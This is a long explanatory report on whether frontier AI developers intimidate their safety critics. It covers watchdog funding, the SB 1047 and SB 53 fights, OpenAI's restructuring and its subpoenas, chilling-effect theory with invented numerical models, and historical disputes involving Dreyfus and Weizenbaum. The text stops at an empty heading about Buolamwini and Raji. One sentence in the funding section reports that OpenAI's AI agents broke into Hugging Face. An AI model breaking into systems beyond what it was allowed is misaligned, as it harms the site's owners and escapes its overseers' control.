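# Intimidation of AI safety critics and its effect on public debate about frontier AI

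## Who criticises the large AI developers, and what is in dispute

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each has critics, including some of its own employees, who publicly fault its safety practices, governance or lobbying. Since 2024, some of these critics have said that developers, or people close to the developers, are trying to intimidate them into silence. They point to subpoenas, contracts that forbid former staff to criticise the company, dismissals, public accusations and election spending. The developers give other explanations, such as the ordinary needs of a lawsuit or a legitimate interest in who funds their critics.

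### The critics and their money

The smallest organisations are watchdog groups, nonprofits that monitor developers and publish or campaign on what they find. One of them, The Midas Project, started in the summer of 2024 with one full-time employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. In a funding appeal late that year, the group reported having run on less than $25,000 and the help of some volunteers. With those resources it had built a tool for tracking changes in AI companies' safety practices, co-led a petition against OpenAI, and pressed an AI coding startup to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000. Johnston thought another $30,000 would pay for a second employee, and admitted that the group did not yet have a strong record of changing what companies do.

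Encode lobbies more than it monitors. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, as a network of student volunteers. It still had only three full-time staff in October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). By the summer of 2026 its website listed ten people, perhaps not all of them full-time. The group takes credit for helping to pass AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which partly explains why a very large company would pay attention to it despite its size.

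The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which funds research and campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, is far bigger. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show spending of $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* entry puts the previous year's spending at $17.4 million. One donor supplied 99 percent of the 2025 revenue, and it must be the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit that gave $45.2 million and has FLI's executive director on its board. Much of the money probably came originally from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch puts his 2021 gift to FLI at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. FLI's *Finances* page describes Buterin as the institute's largest donor "by far" and says he has no role in its decisions.

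Public Citizen, a consumer-rights organisation founded in 1971, is the other large nonprofit among the critics. Public Citizen Foundation's *Financial Statements* record $17.8 million of spending in the year to September 2025, and Impala's *PUBLIC CITIZEN INC* profile gives the separate lobbying arm a budget of $8.3 million for 2024. These sums cover everything from drug prices to energy policy. The accounts do not list AI spending separately, so the amount spent on criticising AI companies is unknown and may be small.

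All of these budgets look small beside the developers'. "It's terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you," Encode's Sunny Gandhi told Goldman in 2025. Contracts and political donations make a better comparison than valuation, because a company can't spend its valuation on its opponents. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft as part of its 2025 restructuring. That is more than five thousand times what FLI spent in 2025, though OpenAI will spread the purchase over years. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife also promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). That pledge exceeded FLI's total spending for 2025, including grants. Brockman has since backed away from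 it, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

Still, the wider AI safety field has wealthy backers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that rich technology donors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into it over a decade. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two outside organisations that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that future money for scrutinising the developers may depend, awkwardly, on what the developers are worth. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy,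 but only if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock-market listings.

The critics' funding matters because OpenAI has made it central to its own explanation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary told reporters that the company wants to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors." Encode says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies. The Midas Project refuses direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors and gifts from those companies' leaders. Public Citizen refuses corporate and government money, and FLI refuses money from any AI company, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's firm.

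These policies leave a gap, because an investor in an AI company need not be an executive of one. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, both invested in Anthropic at the start. Tallinn sits on FLI's board and has donated to it, and FLI helps fund Encode. Musk paid for FLI's first research grants, soon after its founding in 2014. O'Leary's question is therefore reasonable, and some groups do receive money, directly or through another group, from a person with a stake in a competitor. This does not mean that such donors choose what the groups say. FLI's largest donor made his fortune in cryptocurrency, and FLI says that Tallinn, who has one of five votes on its board, is the only donor who influences its positions.

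Other critics are academics. Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at the University of California, Berkeley, endorsed a state safety bill in a personal capacity in a California State Senate press release. But the Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. Critics also disagree with one another. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, complained to the Inquirer that funding for the opposing camps has polarised the field while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

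Other critics are current or former insiders, who have knowledge that outsiders lack. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices. Jeffrey Ladish quit Anthropic's security team in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might evade human control. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has accused the company of dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work. Current employees speak up less often. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly questioned the company's treatment of its critics and called doing so "possibly a risk to my whole career."

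### Two bills and a restructuring

Much of the pressure on these people arose from three disputes. The earliest was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied to developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused catastrophic harm. Encode co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, arguing that it would hold back innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. The campaign against the bill included some false claims about its contents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their actual use was. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Revanur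 said the defeat helped make the next bill possible.

That next bill was SB 53, which Newsom signed at the end of September 2025. It has no audit requirement and relies mainly on disclosure. Certain frontier developers must publish a framework for managing the gravest risks and issue a transparency report whenever they deploy or substantially modify a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the law protects employee whistleblowers. Revanur concedes that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily, and thinks the law is valuable mainly because it gives a large state the capacity to act later. The dispute with OpenAI was over a request it made to Newsom's office during negotiations. OpenAI wanted the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency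 or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice for AI. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the key requirements. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote afterwards that the company had "worked to improve" the bill. Companies that face several regulators often ask for one set of rules, so the request was not unusual. How much it would have weakened SB 53 depends on how demanding the substitute agreements were.

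The third dispute concerned what kind of organisation OpenAI is. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business, controlled by the nonprofit, in 2019. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing that business. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, was already suing the company over its departure from its nonprofit mission. Encode filed an amicus brief (a submission from someone outside the case) that backed some of Musk's arguments. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that twelve former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked the judge for permission to file one too. After nearly a year of talks with the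 attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose).

OpenAI describes its new structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry." Not For Private Gain, the coalition that campaigned against the original plan with Encode among its leaders, counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general had won. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, chiefly because the new company's directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders in decisions on safety and security. The statement also called the result "inherently contrary" to that mission. It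 is hard to tell from outside how much the campaign influenced the attorneys general. The Chronicle of Philanthropy has since reported unease among other nonprofits about the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about $130 billion, and about the independence of its board.

### Pressure, intimidation and effect

Arguments about whether developers intimidate their critics often involve three different questions. One is whether anybody applied pressure, meaning any act that makes criticising a developer more burdensome, whatever its purpose. This is usually the easiest to establish. At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas in 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), and a subpoena takes up its recipient's time and probably leads to legal fees, even when the sender has an excellent reason.

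Pressure counts as intimidation only if it was meant to deter speech. A company may instead want to find out whether a rival is funding its opponents, or it may want to punish those opponents, or both. An internal message stating the aim would nearly settle the question, but such messages rarely become public. Without one, observers have to infer the purpose from the timing, the choice of targets, and whether a demand went further than its stated reason required. An overly broad demand is weaker evidence than it seems, because lawyers habitually ask for more than they need.

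A chilling effect occurs when people withhold, soften or delay lawful speech because they fear the consequences. Intimidation does not always produce one, and can even bring its target a larger audience. Chilling can also happen when nobody intends it or makes a threat, because people react to what might happen. By late 2024, for example, Johnston had heard that some institutional funders found The Midas Project hard to support because work so adversarial carried "excess reputational and legal risk."

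Effects are also the hardest of the three to observe. People whom pressure silences completely make no public complaint, so the complaints on record come from people who were not silenced, at least on that occasion. Achiam, for example, plainly saw a risk to his career but posted anyway. Silence also has causes other than fear. Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that many in the AI safety movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. If he is right, some criticism goes unspoken because of friendship, shared donors or hopes of a job.

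No single kind of evidence can answer all three questions. The available evidence includes theories of deterrence, the history of earlier disputes in AI, documents from the 2025 subpoenas, contracts and dismissals at the companies, and court rulings. It also includes public statements, campaign spending, surveys, statistical studies and records of what the critics went on to say and do.

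## Theory: how pressure could silence critics, and how it could backfire

*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces the phrase "chilling effect" to a 1951 law review article. American courts were then dealing with loyalty oaths and other anti-communist measures, and some judges worried that these would frighten people out of saying things they had a right to say. Justice William Brennan restated the worry in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case. Brennan wrote that critics of officials may hold back true statements because they doubt they can prove them in court or fear the expense of trying, and so make only statements that "steer far wider of the unlawful zone."

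### Legal error, expense and conformity

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, developed this into a general theory. Courts make mistakes, so even a person who knows that a planned statement is lawful must allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise. Defending the statement also costs money, even if the speaker wins. A rational speaker will therefore sometimes choose not to make a lawful statement. Schauer accepted some deterrence, since libel law is supposed to discourage libel. In his sense, a watchdog group that drops an accusation after a lawyer's letter has been chilled only if the accusation was true.

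Speech may be unusually easy to deter. Canes-Wrone and Dorf (2015), in *Measuring the Chilling Effect*, explain that information is a public good, so the speaker collects only part of its value. A group that exposes a flaw in a developer's safety plan might benefit millions of people and get only some press coverage and perhaps a donation in return, but it would have to pay the whole legal bill. This argument is weaker for a watchdog group than for an academic with other things to write about, because donors fund the group to criticise companies, and it would soon have little reason to exist if it stopped.

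The legal doctrine is mainly about the state. Youn (2013) defines a First Amendment chilling effect as an effect of governmental action. A company cannot fine or imprison anyone, but it can sue. As a party to a lawsuit, it can also send a third-party subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone outside the case. Much of what Schauer described, such as lawyers' fees and uncertainty about the outcome, comes with a subpoena no matter who sends it.

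Penney thinks Schauer's account is largely wrong about why people go quiet. He argues that people often don't know the law and seldom weigh risks and benefits as the theory requires. One review of research on criminal punishment called the deterrent effect of punishment "modest to negligible." The theory also fits badly with cases where nobody faces a legal threat, such as the drop in visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles that Penney found after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. In Penney's alternative, which he developed further in a 2025 book, people who are unsure how to act look for the relevant social norm and conform to it. He holds that they sometimes say nothing but more often say something safer. Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov had made a similar argument about surveillance in *The Conforming Effect*, adding that people may conform without realizing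 it.

Most of the evidence that Penney cites against deterrence concerns crime. He says that it carries over to civil law, but concedes that researchers have tested this less thoroughly. A nonprofit's board deciding whether to publish a report on OpenAI is much more like Schauer's calculating speaker than a burglar is. A junior researcher wondering whether to sign an open letter is probably closer to Penney's conformist. The two theories suggest different remedies. Free lawyers and insurance should bring the criticism back if legal cost is the problem, but they would do little if the problem is conformity. In that case, seeing a respected colleague continue to speak out might do more.

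Kendrick, in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, objects to how much courts have built on the idea of a chilling effect. The claim that a law chills speech is a prediction about what people would say under a different law. A court that then changes the law must also predict how speakers will respond to the remedy. Penney quotes Kendrick as calling the evidence for such claims "flimsy." Kendrick doesn't deny that the effect is real, and thinks it unsound to dismiss the fear of it merely because nobody can measure it. It seems right to me to start any account of AI critics from the same position, that some chilling is likely but its size in a given case is an open question.

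### A model of the decision to speak

Schauer's account reduces to one line. A critic speaks if

B > p × C

where B is the expected benefit to the critic of speaking, p is the probability that speaking brings on a legal demand, and C is the cost of dealing with that demand. Only the added probability counts. If a company would subpoena a group whatever it published, the group gains nothing by keeping quiet.

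Suppose two watchdog groups have annual budgets of $75,000 and $10 million. (All figures in this example are invented.) Each is deciding whether to publish a critical report that it values at $5,000. Each sees a 5 percent chance that the report will bring a subpoena, which would cost $50,000 in legal fees and staff time. The expected cost is $2,500 for both groups, so both publish.

This ignores how differently a $50,000 bill would affect the two groups. It is half a percent of the larger group's annual budget but two-thirds of the smaller group's, and if the smaller group has only $20,000 in the bank, it can't pay. Suppose it would then have to close, and that its founder values the work it would otherwise have done at $300,000. For the small group, C is now $300,000 and the expected cost is $15,000, so it shelves a report that the large group would still publish. The small group would shelve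 the report if it put the chance of a subpoena above about 1.7 percent, while the large group would do so only above 10 percent.

The difference grows when groups publish repeatedly. A group that published twenty such reports a year, each with an independent 5 percent chance of drawing a subpoena, would have a 64 percent chance of receiving at least one. The large group could budget for the average cost of $50,000 a year, but the small group would probably not survive the year. The 64 percent figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the actual risk, because real subpoenas are not independent and a company may send several at once in a single lawsuit. Still, a group that repeatedly takes a small risk of ruin faces a large risk over time.

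Insurance can protect against this kind of risk. If the small group could buy a policy that covered subpoenas with a $5,000 deductible, a legal demand would be costly but would not force it to close. Without the policy, the group again risks the whole $300,000, even if a demand is no more likely than before. Insurers care much more about how many claims a customer will generate than about whether the customer is in the right, so one legal demand can leave a group uninsured and make the next one more dangerous. This may have happened to The Midas Project, which insurers turned down after OpenAI subpoenaed it.

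Critics who are sued can lose money even if they are never found liable. Acheson and Wohlschlegel (2018), in *The Economics of Weaponized Defamation Lawsuits*, argue that publishers fear the cost of litigation at least as much as the cost of losing. They describe how the British Chiropractic Association sued the science writer Simon Singh for libel in England. The association dropped the suit after an unfavourable ruling, but Singh reported that his defence had still cost him £200,000 that he would not get back. English courts normally order the loser to pay much of the winner's costs. In the United States each side generally pays its own, so an American in Singh's position could expect to recover less.

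A lawyer can often reduce C by negotiating a narrower request or by filing a motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel or limit the subpoena. A lawyer can also explain what the demand requires. People without a lawyer have to guess how much they could lose, and may well guess too high. But legal advice may also make people more cautious. Acheson and Wohlschlegel cite English research suggesting that internet publishers with better access to legal advice were more likely to abandon stories because of libel law. Their lawyers may have told them about risks they had not known about.

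### One target, many onlookers

Acheson and Wohlschlegel also model why somebody might sue at a loss. A public figure faces two journalists in turn. Some public figures gain from suing, because they have cheap lawyers or enjoy punishing the press, while others end up worse off, and the journalists can't tell which kind they face. A public figure who would end up worse off may therefore sue the first journalist anyway, so that the second will think they gain from suing and drop the story. The newspaper owner Robert Maxwell won few of his libel cases, but his threats often kept people quiet, and much of his financial misconduct went unreported until after his death.

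A single subpoena can silence many groups, including ones that never received it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that twenty small groups like the one above each put the chance of a subpoena at 1 percent. The expected cost to each is $3,000, so all of them publish. Then a developer subpoenas one group, and the other nineteen raise their estimate to 5 percent. Their expected cost rises to $15,000 each, and they stop publishing. The subpoenaed group can't pay the $50,000 and has to close.

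Brennan made a related point in a 1965 case about a Louisiana law, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chilling Effect*. An appeal might protect the defendants, but it would not help other people who kept quiet while they waited for the result. Penney's (2017) survey, reported in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, found signs of "secondary chilling effects" among people whose contacts, but not they themselves, had received legal demands. The survey asked about hypothetical situations, though, and people may be braver or more timid in real ones. Acheson and Wohlschlegel admit that there is no systematic evidence that a person's litigiousness affects what the media publish, and they rely on anecdotes and on what they find plausible.

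Acheson and Wohlschlegel point out that an honest person may also want a reputation for suing, because a person who never sues invites false accusations. The model therefore doesn't prove that someone who sues a critic has a bad motive. A subpoena is even weaker evidence of one, because the sender may simply need the documents for its case.

### Softer criticism and early defiance

So far the critic has chosen only whether to publish. In *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025), people choose how much dissent to express, on a scale from 0 to 1. The authority, which may be a government or a corporation, tolerates dissent up to some level and punishes whatever it notices above that.

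If every offence carries the same penalty, people who want to go a little beyond the limit stop at it, because a bit more frankness isn't worth the full penalty. People who want to go much further may speak anyway, if they are bold enough. Suppose the limit is 0.2, the authority sees everything, and the penalty is half the weight people put on speaking freely. Somebody who wants to speak at 0.6 will drop to 0.2, while somebody who wants to speak at 0.8 will do so. If the penalty instead grows with the offence and the authority misses some of it, mild dissenters say what they like and the strongest ones tone themselves down.

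A subpoena looks more like the flat penalty, because it costs about as much to answer whether the recipient was polite or rude. If the model holds, this kind of pressure would silence moderate critics first and leave the fiercest still speaking. There would then be less criticism overall, but it would be harsher on average.

Daymude and colleagues also simulate an authority that starts out moderate and adjusts its policy by trial and error, keeping changes that lower the combined burden of dissent and of punishing it. Whether and how quickly it suppresses dissent depends heavily on how much punishment people will put up with early on, because early defiance makes severe punishment more burdensome for the authority. A watchdog group that publishes its subpoena and carries on may therefore protect other groups as well as itself. However, the simulation doesn't include journalists, donors or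 legislators, who would have to react for pressure to backfire badly.

### Four hypotheses

In the one-line model, pressure raises p, but it can also raise B. A large company's subpoena to a small nonprofit may well get more press coverage than anything the nonprofit has published, and the coverage may bring in enough donations to pay the lawyers and keep the group open. If the attention also raised the value of the small group's next report from $5,000 to $20,000, the group would publish despite an expected cost of $15,000. This is a backlash effect, an increase in attention to or support for a critic caused by the attempt to silence them. Singh's case produced one, and many people regard the case as a main driver of England's 2013 libel reforms.

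The extra attention that intimidation attracts goes mostly to its target, but the fear also spreads to onlookers. A subpoena could therefore bring its recipient a larger audience while making onlookers less willing to speak. Researchers who studied only recipients would then conclude that the pressure had failed.

Criticism may also move elsewhere (displacement). Acheson and Wohlschlegel mention a report that called Donald Trump a "libel bully." In 2016 the American Bar Association refused to publish it for fear that Trump would sue, and the report appeared on another website. The refusal then became a news story, so the case involved chilling and some backlash as well as displacement.

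The fourth hypothesis is that pressure may have no important effect. In *The Myth of the Chilling Effect*, Bedi (2021) wrote that the law had relied on the idea of a chilling effect for seventy years, but researchers had done little or no empirical work on whether it exists.

| Hypothesis | What targets do | What other critics do | Attention and funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilling effect | Publish less, later or more mildly | Small and uninsured groups drop out first | Flat or falling |
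| Backlash effect | Publish as much or more | New critics join in | Rise soon after the pressure becomes public |
| Displacement | Switch subject or channel | Make the points that targets have dropped | Move to the new speakers |
| No effect | Continue as before | Continue as before | Follow the general news about AI |

These are harder to tell apart than they look in the table. Criticism of AI companies may grow simply because AI is in the news more, which could hide a chilling effect or be mistaken for a backlash. Comparing groups that received subpoenas with similar groups that did not would help correct for this. But if the subpoenas frightened the second set of groups too, the comparison will understate the effect and could miss it altogether.

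### People who say nothing

Karst's *Chilling Effect* explains that when a law restricts speech, people who are too afraid to speak are never prosecuted, so they never get the chance to challenge the law in court. Similarly, complaints about intimidation in public debate come from people who are still speaking, so they can miss those who have been silenced.

The pressure on these people may still have worked, by leading them to drop other projects or by driving colleagues out of the field.

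Counting acts of pressure is not a reliable way to measure how far critics have been silenced. Daymude and colleagues show that an authority can silence everyone without punishing anyone if it tolerates no dissent, detects all of it and makes a credible threat of severe enough punishment. A year with no subpoenas could therefore mean that developers left their critics alone, or that the critics had already stopped speaking out.

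Canes-Wrone and Dorf could not find data on the amount or quality of speech before and after a law took effect, which they would have needed to detect chilled speech. They studied abortion instead, because American states keep records of it. Laws against late-term abortions were associated with fewer abortions in roughly the month before the ban applied, when the procedure was still legal, even after controlling for public opinion and the number of providers. Detecting this effect required a count of lawful abortions close to the legal limit, and there is no similar count of the reports that watchdog groups considered writing.

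The best substitutes are records made for other reasons, such as an early draft, board minutes or an insurer's refusal letter. Anonymous surveys can reach people who will not speak publicly, though their answers are hard to check. Public testimony needs more care, because critics have interests of their own. A group can gain coverage and money by saying it was intimidated, but admitting that it backed down could embarrass it in front of its donors.

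## Historical cases: how the AI field treated its critics from 1965 to 2021

AI researchers were quarrelling with their critics long before anyone subpoenaed a watchdog group. Four disputes between 1965 and 2021 left enough letters, memos and public statements to show roughly who did what to whom. They show how pressure can work and what a critic can do about it, but they provide very little evidence of how often it happened, because all of these critics became famous. A student who dropped a critical thesis in 1966 after a supervisor privately discouraged it would have left no record.

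In these disputes, critics faced both harsh rebuttals and threats to their jobs or right to publish, and the two are easy to confuse. A harsh rebuttal is unpleasant, but anyone who publishes a claim invites it, and in the long run it should hurt critics more if they are wrong. A threat works just as well against a critic who is right.

### Hubert Dreyfus and the AI researchers at MIT

In the early 1960s Hubert Dreyfus was an untenured junior philosopher at MIT. His brother Stuart worked on computers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate its AI programme (Brey, 2001). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, led that programme and probably disliked his evaluation.

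In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus argued that AI research repeatedly went from early success to optimism to unexpected difficulties. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program that Newell and Simon had helped write. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus called the field's "most unequivocal failure." He argued that people can notice things at the edge of their attention, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity, and that a digital computer could do none of these. Some kinds of intelligent activity would therefore have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort."

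The paper was also rude. Dreyfus accused Simon of giving a misleading impression of how well chess programs were doing, and called the result "intellectual smog." Paul Armer, who had hired him at RAND, held the paper back for a while, but eventually decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to withhold it.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT and one of the leading AI researchers of the time, wrote the most detailed reply, a draft memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He objected that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that no method would work. Dreyfus had said that computers could master checkers but not chess. Papert pointed out that nobody could search either game to the end, and that they differed only in degree. A player has about 7 legal moves in a typical checkers position and about 30 in chess, so looking six moves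 ahead means examining roughly 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. That difference is a serious obstacle for a small computer but a much less serious one for a big computer. Papert's objection that has aged best is that Dreyfus never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

Papert was at least as rude as Dreyfus had been. He called Dreyfus's paper irresponsible, said its facts were "almost always wrong," and compared Dreyfus unfavourably with his own maiden Aunt Agatha. He also arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game beside Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play "even amateur chess." Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the day, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence,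 but Papert could fairly answer that the rest of the paper did make predictions.

Dreyfus was able to answer these humiliations, and he did, but his tenure case is more troubling. Harvard University's *In Memoriam* reports that it was "in limbo," partly because MIT's powerful AI researchers objected. MIT eventually gave him tenure. He left for Berkeley in 1968 and taught philosophy there for the rest of his career.

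Without the letters in Dreyfus's tenure file, nobody can say whether the delay was intimidation. Universities are supposed to ask experts about a candidate's work, and Papert obviously believed that Dreyfus didn't understand computers. But some of these experts were also colleagues or friends of the people whose honesty Dreyfus had questioned. An objection would have delayed his tenure whether it was made out of revenge or professional conscience.

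In the best-known story about his time at MIT, Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me." Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, treat the boycott as a legend and are sceptical of the people who now present Dreyfus as a prophet. But Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who disagreed with Dreyfus about AI, remembered being the only member of the AI community seen eating with him, which he did on purpose because he thought the others were behaving badly. Although both men were speaking from memory, Weizenbaum had no obvious motive to bolster Dreyfus's story. If "dared" is accurate, the people under most pressure were younger AI researchers who might have liked to talk to him.

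Dreyfus himself was not silenced. He expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and was still revising it twenty years later. Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985) describes howls of outrage from AI researchers, many of whom gradually came to accept that intelligent machines were much further off than they had thought. In 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed a long review essay on the book's latest edition. The review, *Embedded or embodied?* (Collins, 1996), accepted the validity of Dreyfus's arguments but found three essential faults.

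Dreyfus was right that the methods of 1965 would not soon achieve what AI researchers had predicted, but he was wrong about what digital computers could ever do. People who tell his story as a parable about ignored critics usually leave out this error. He told Science 85 that his "real hunch" was that people would have given up on AI within 20 years. A digital computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted but without any new kind of machine. Digital computers have since learned to translate and to recognise patterns, two of Dreyfus's main examples of stagnation.

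### Joseph Weizenbaum and John McCarthy

Weizenbaum was soon in trouble with the same community, but he was much harder to hurt because he was a distinguished computer scientist and MIT professor. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and he was disturbed by how much people read into it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that there are things computers should not do even if they can.

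Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, boiled the book down to a short argument. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, gave it these steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience can't be put into language.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that need understanding of, and empathy for, human problems.

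Buchanan doubted that the first step was as simple as it looked. Voting, for example, treats people as anonymous units, and that is a good thing. He also objected to Weizenbaum's suggestion that a scientist need not give reasons for stopping a line of research. He asked how the public and its representatives could make informed decisions if scientists didn't explain theirs. He disliked the book's "backbiting" but still thought it deserved "discussion and contemplation".

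John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and had coined the term "artificial intelligence," was less patient. In an early draft of his review, McCarthy (1976), he complained that Weizenbaum was hard to pin down because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them. The draft circulated by computer network in March 1976, months before the review appeared in print. In it, McCarthy criticized the book's argument, but he also linked the book to the politics of the "new left" and hinted to outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind it.

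Weizenbaum was furious about the "new left" label and the remark about appointments in McCarthy's review of his book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that "pinko" and "commie" had been used the same way not long before. He called the remark about appointments "bizarre and absurd" and such tactics "simply indecent." He also rejected most of what McCarthy had listed as the book's main points. For instance, he wrote that he had never said computers could not reason as powerfully as people. His claim was that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human matters, because it would not have lived a human life.

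Two days later, McCarthy (1976) gave some ground in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He said that the "new left" sentence was not central and would have to go unless he could put it more clearly. He agreed that he should reword the remark about academic politics, but then elaborated on it for a paragraph. He also admitted to a "misstatement" about science being the main source of knowledge. He challenged Weizenbaum to a public debate at MIT, proposing to leave out academic politics, the sources of either man's views and the merits of the Defense Department.

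McCarthy's letter also explains why he was so angry. Weizenbaum had called some AI research obscene, including a project to build a computer psychotherapist. McCarthy thought that once people regarded a colleague's work as obscene, they would start asking how to prevent it. He believed that a movement for "technology assessment" was seeking the power to approve scientific research, and that Weizenbaum was helping it. Although he was the most powerful man in the argument, McCarthy felt he was defending free inquiry against people who wanted to shut it down. Executives at AI companies today may feel the same way, which is a reason to be cautious about reading bad faith into an aggressive reply.

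In 1976, Weizenbaum quoted an internal memo without naming its writer, and McCarthy pressed him on this in his review. Weizenbaum replied that he had promised not to give the name. McCarthy already knew that the writer was Edward Fredkin of MIT. The file in which he kept Weizenbaum's reply ends with a message to Fredkin, asking whether he had really given permission on those terms. McCarthy may only have wanted to catch Weizenbaum in a lie, but insiders who expect such a message have a reason not to share memos.

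The rest of the affair was very open. Benjamin Kuipers, then a graduate student at MIT, told McCarthy that he liked the review, but enclosed his own notes on the book's good points. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, saw "important concerns" obscured by "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers. That September Buchanan compiled a Stanford memo containing his own review, McCarthy's, and one by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. A message from Weizenbaum (1976) to Buchanan shows that Buchanan invited him to comment on all three. Weizenbaum believed that Lederberg had revised his review partly in response to his objections, and Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book reviews*, pointed out that he had changed one sentence. Weizenbaum also complained that McCarthy would not revise his.

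In his review, McCarthy tried to discredit Weizenbaum as well as refute him, but there is no sign that anyone threatened Weizenbaum's job, and he kept it. The two were still arguing ten years later, as McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986) shows. Many accounts describe Weizenbaum as a lonely figure among computer scientists for the rest of his life, though he had allies outside the field, such as the historian Lewis Mumford. The German translation of Weizenbaum's book reached a fifteenth printing in 2020 (Sarasin, 2022), and *The Limits of Computation* uses the book to discuss ChatGPT.

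The one-line model of a critic's decision fits Dreyfus and Weizenbaum fairly well. They faced similar hostility, but it could do far more harm to Dreyfus, who had no tenure when he published, than to Weizenbaum, who had a secure post. Neither needed anything else from the people he criticised, since Dreyfus could judge Simon's chess program from Simon's papers and Weizenbaum could write his own programs.

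### Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Amazon

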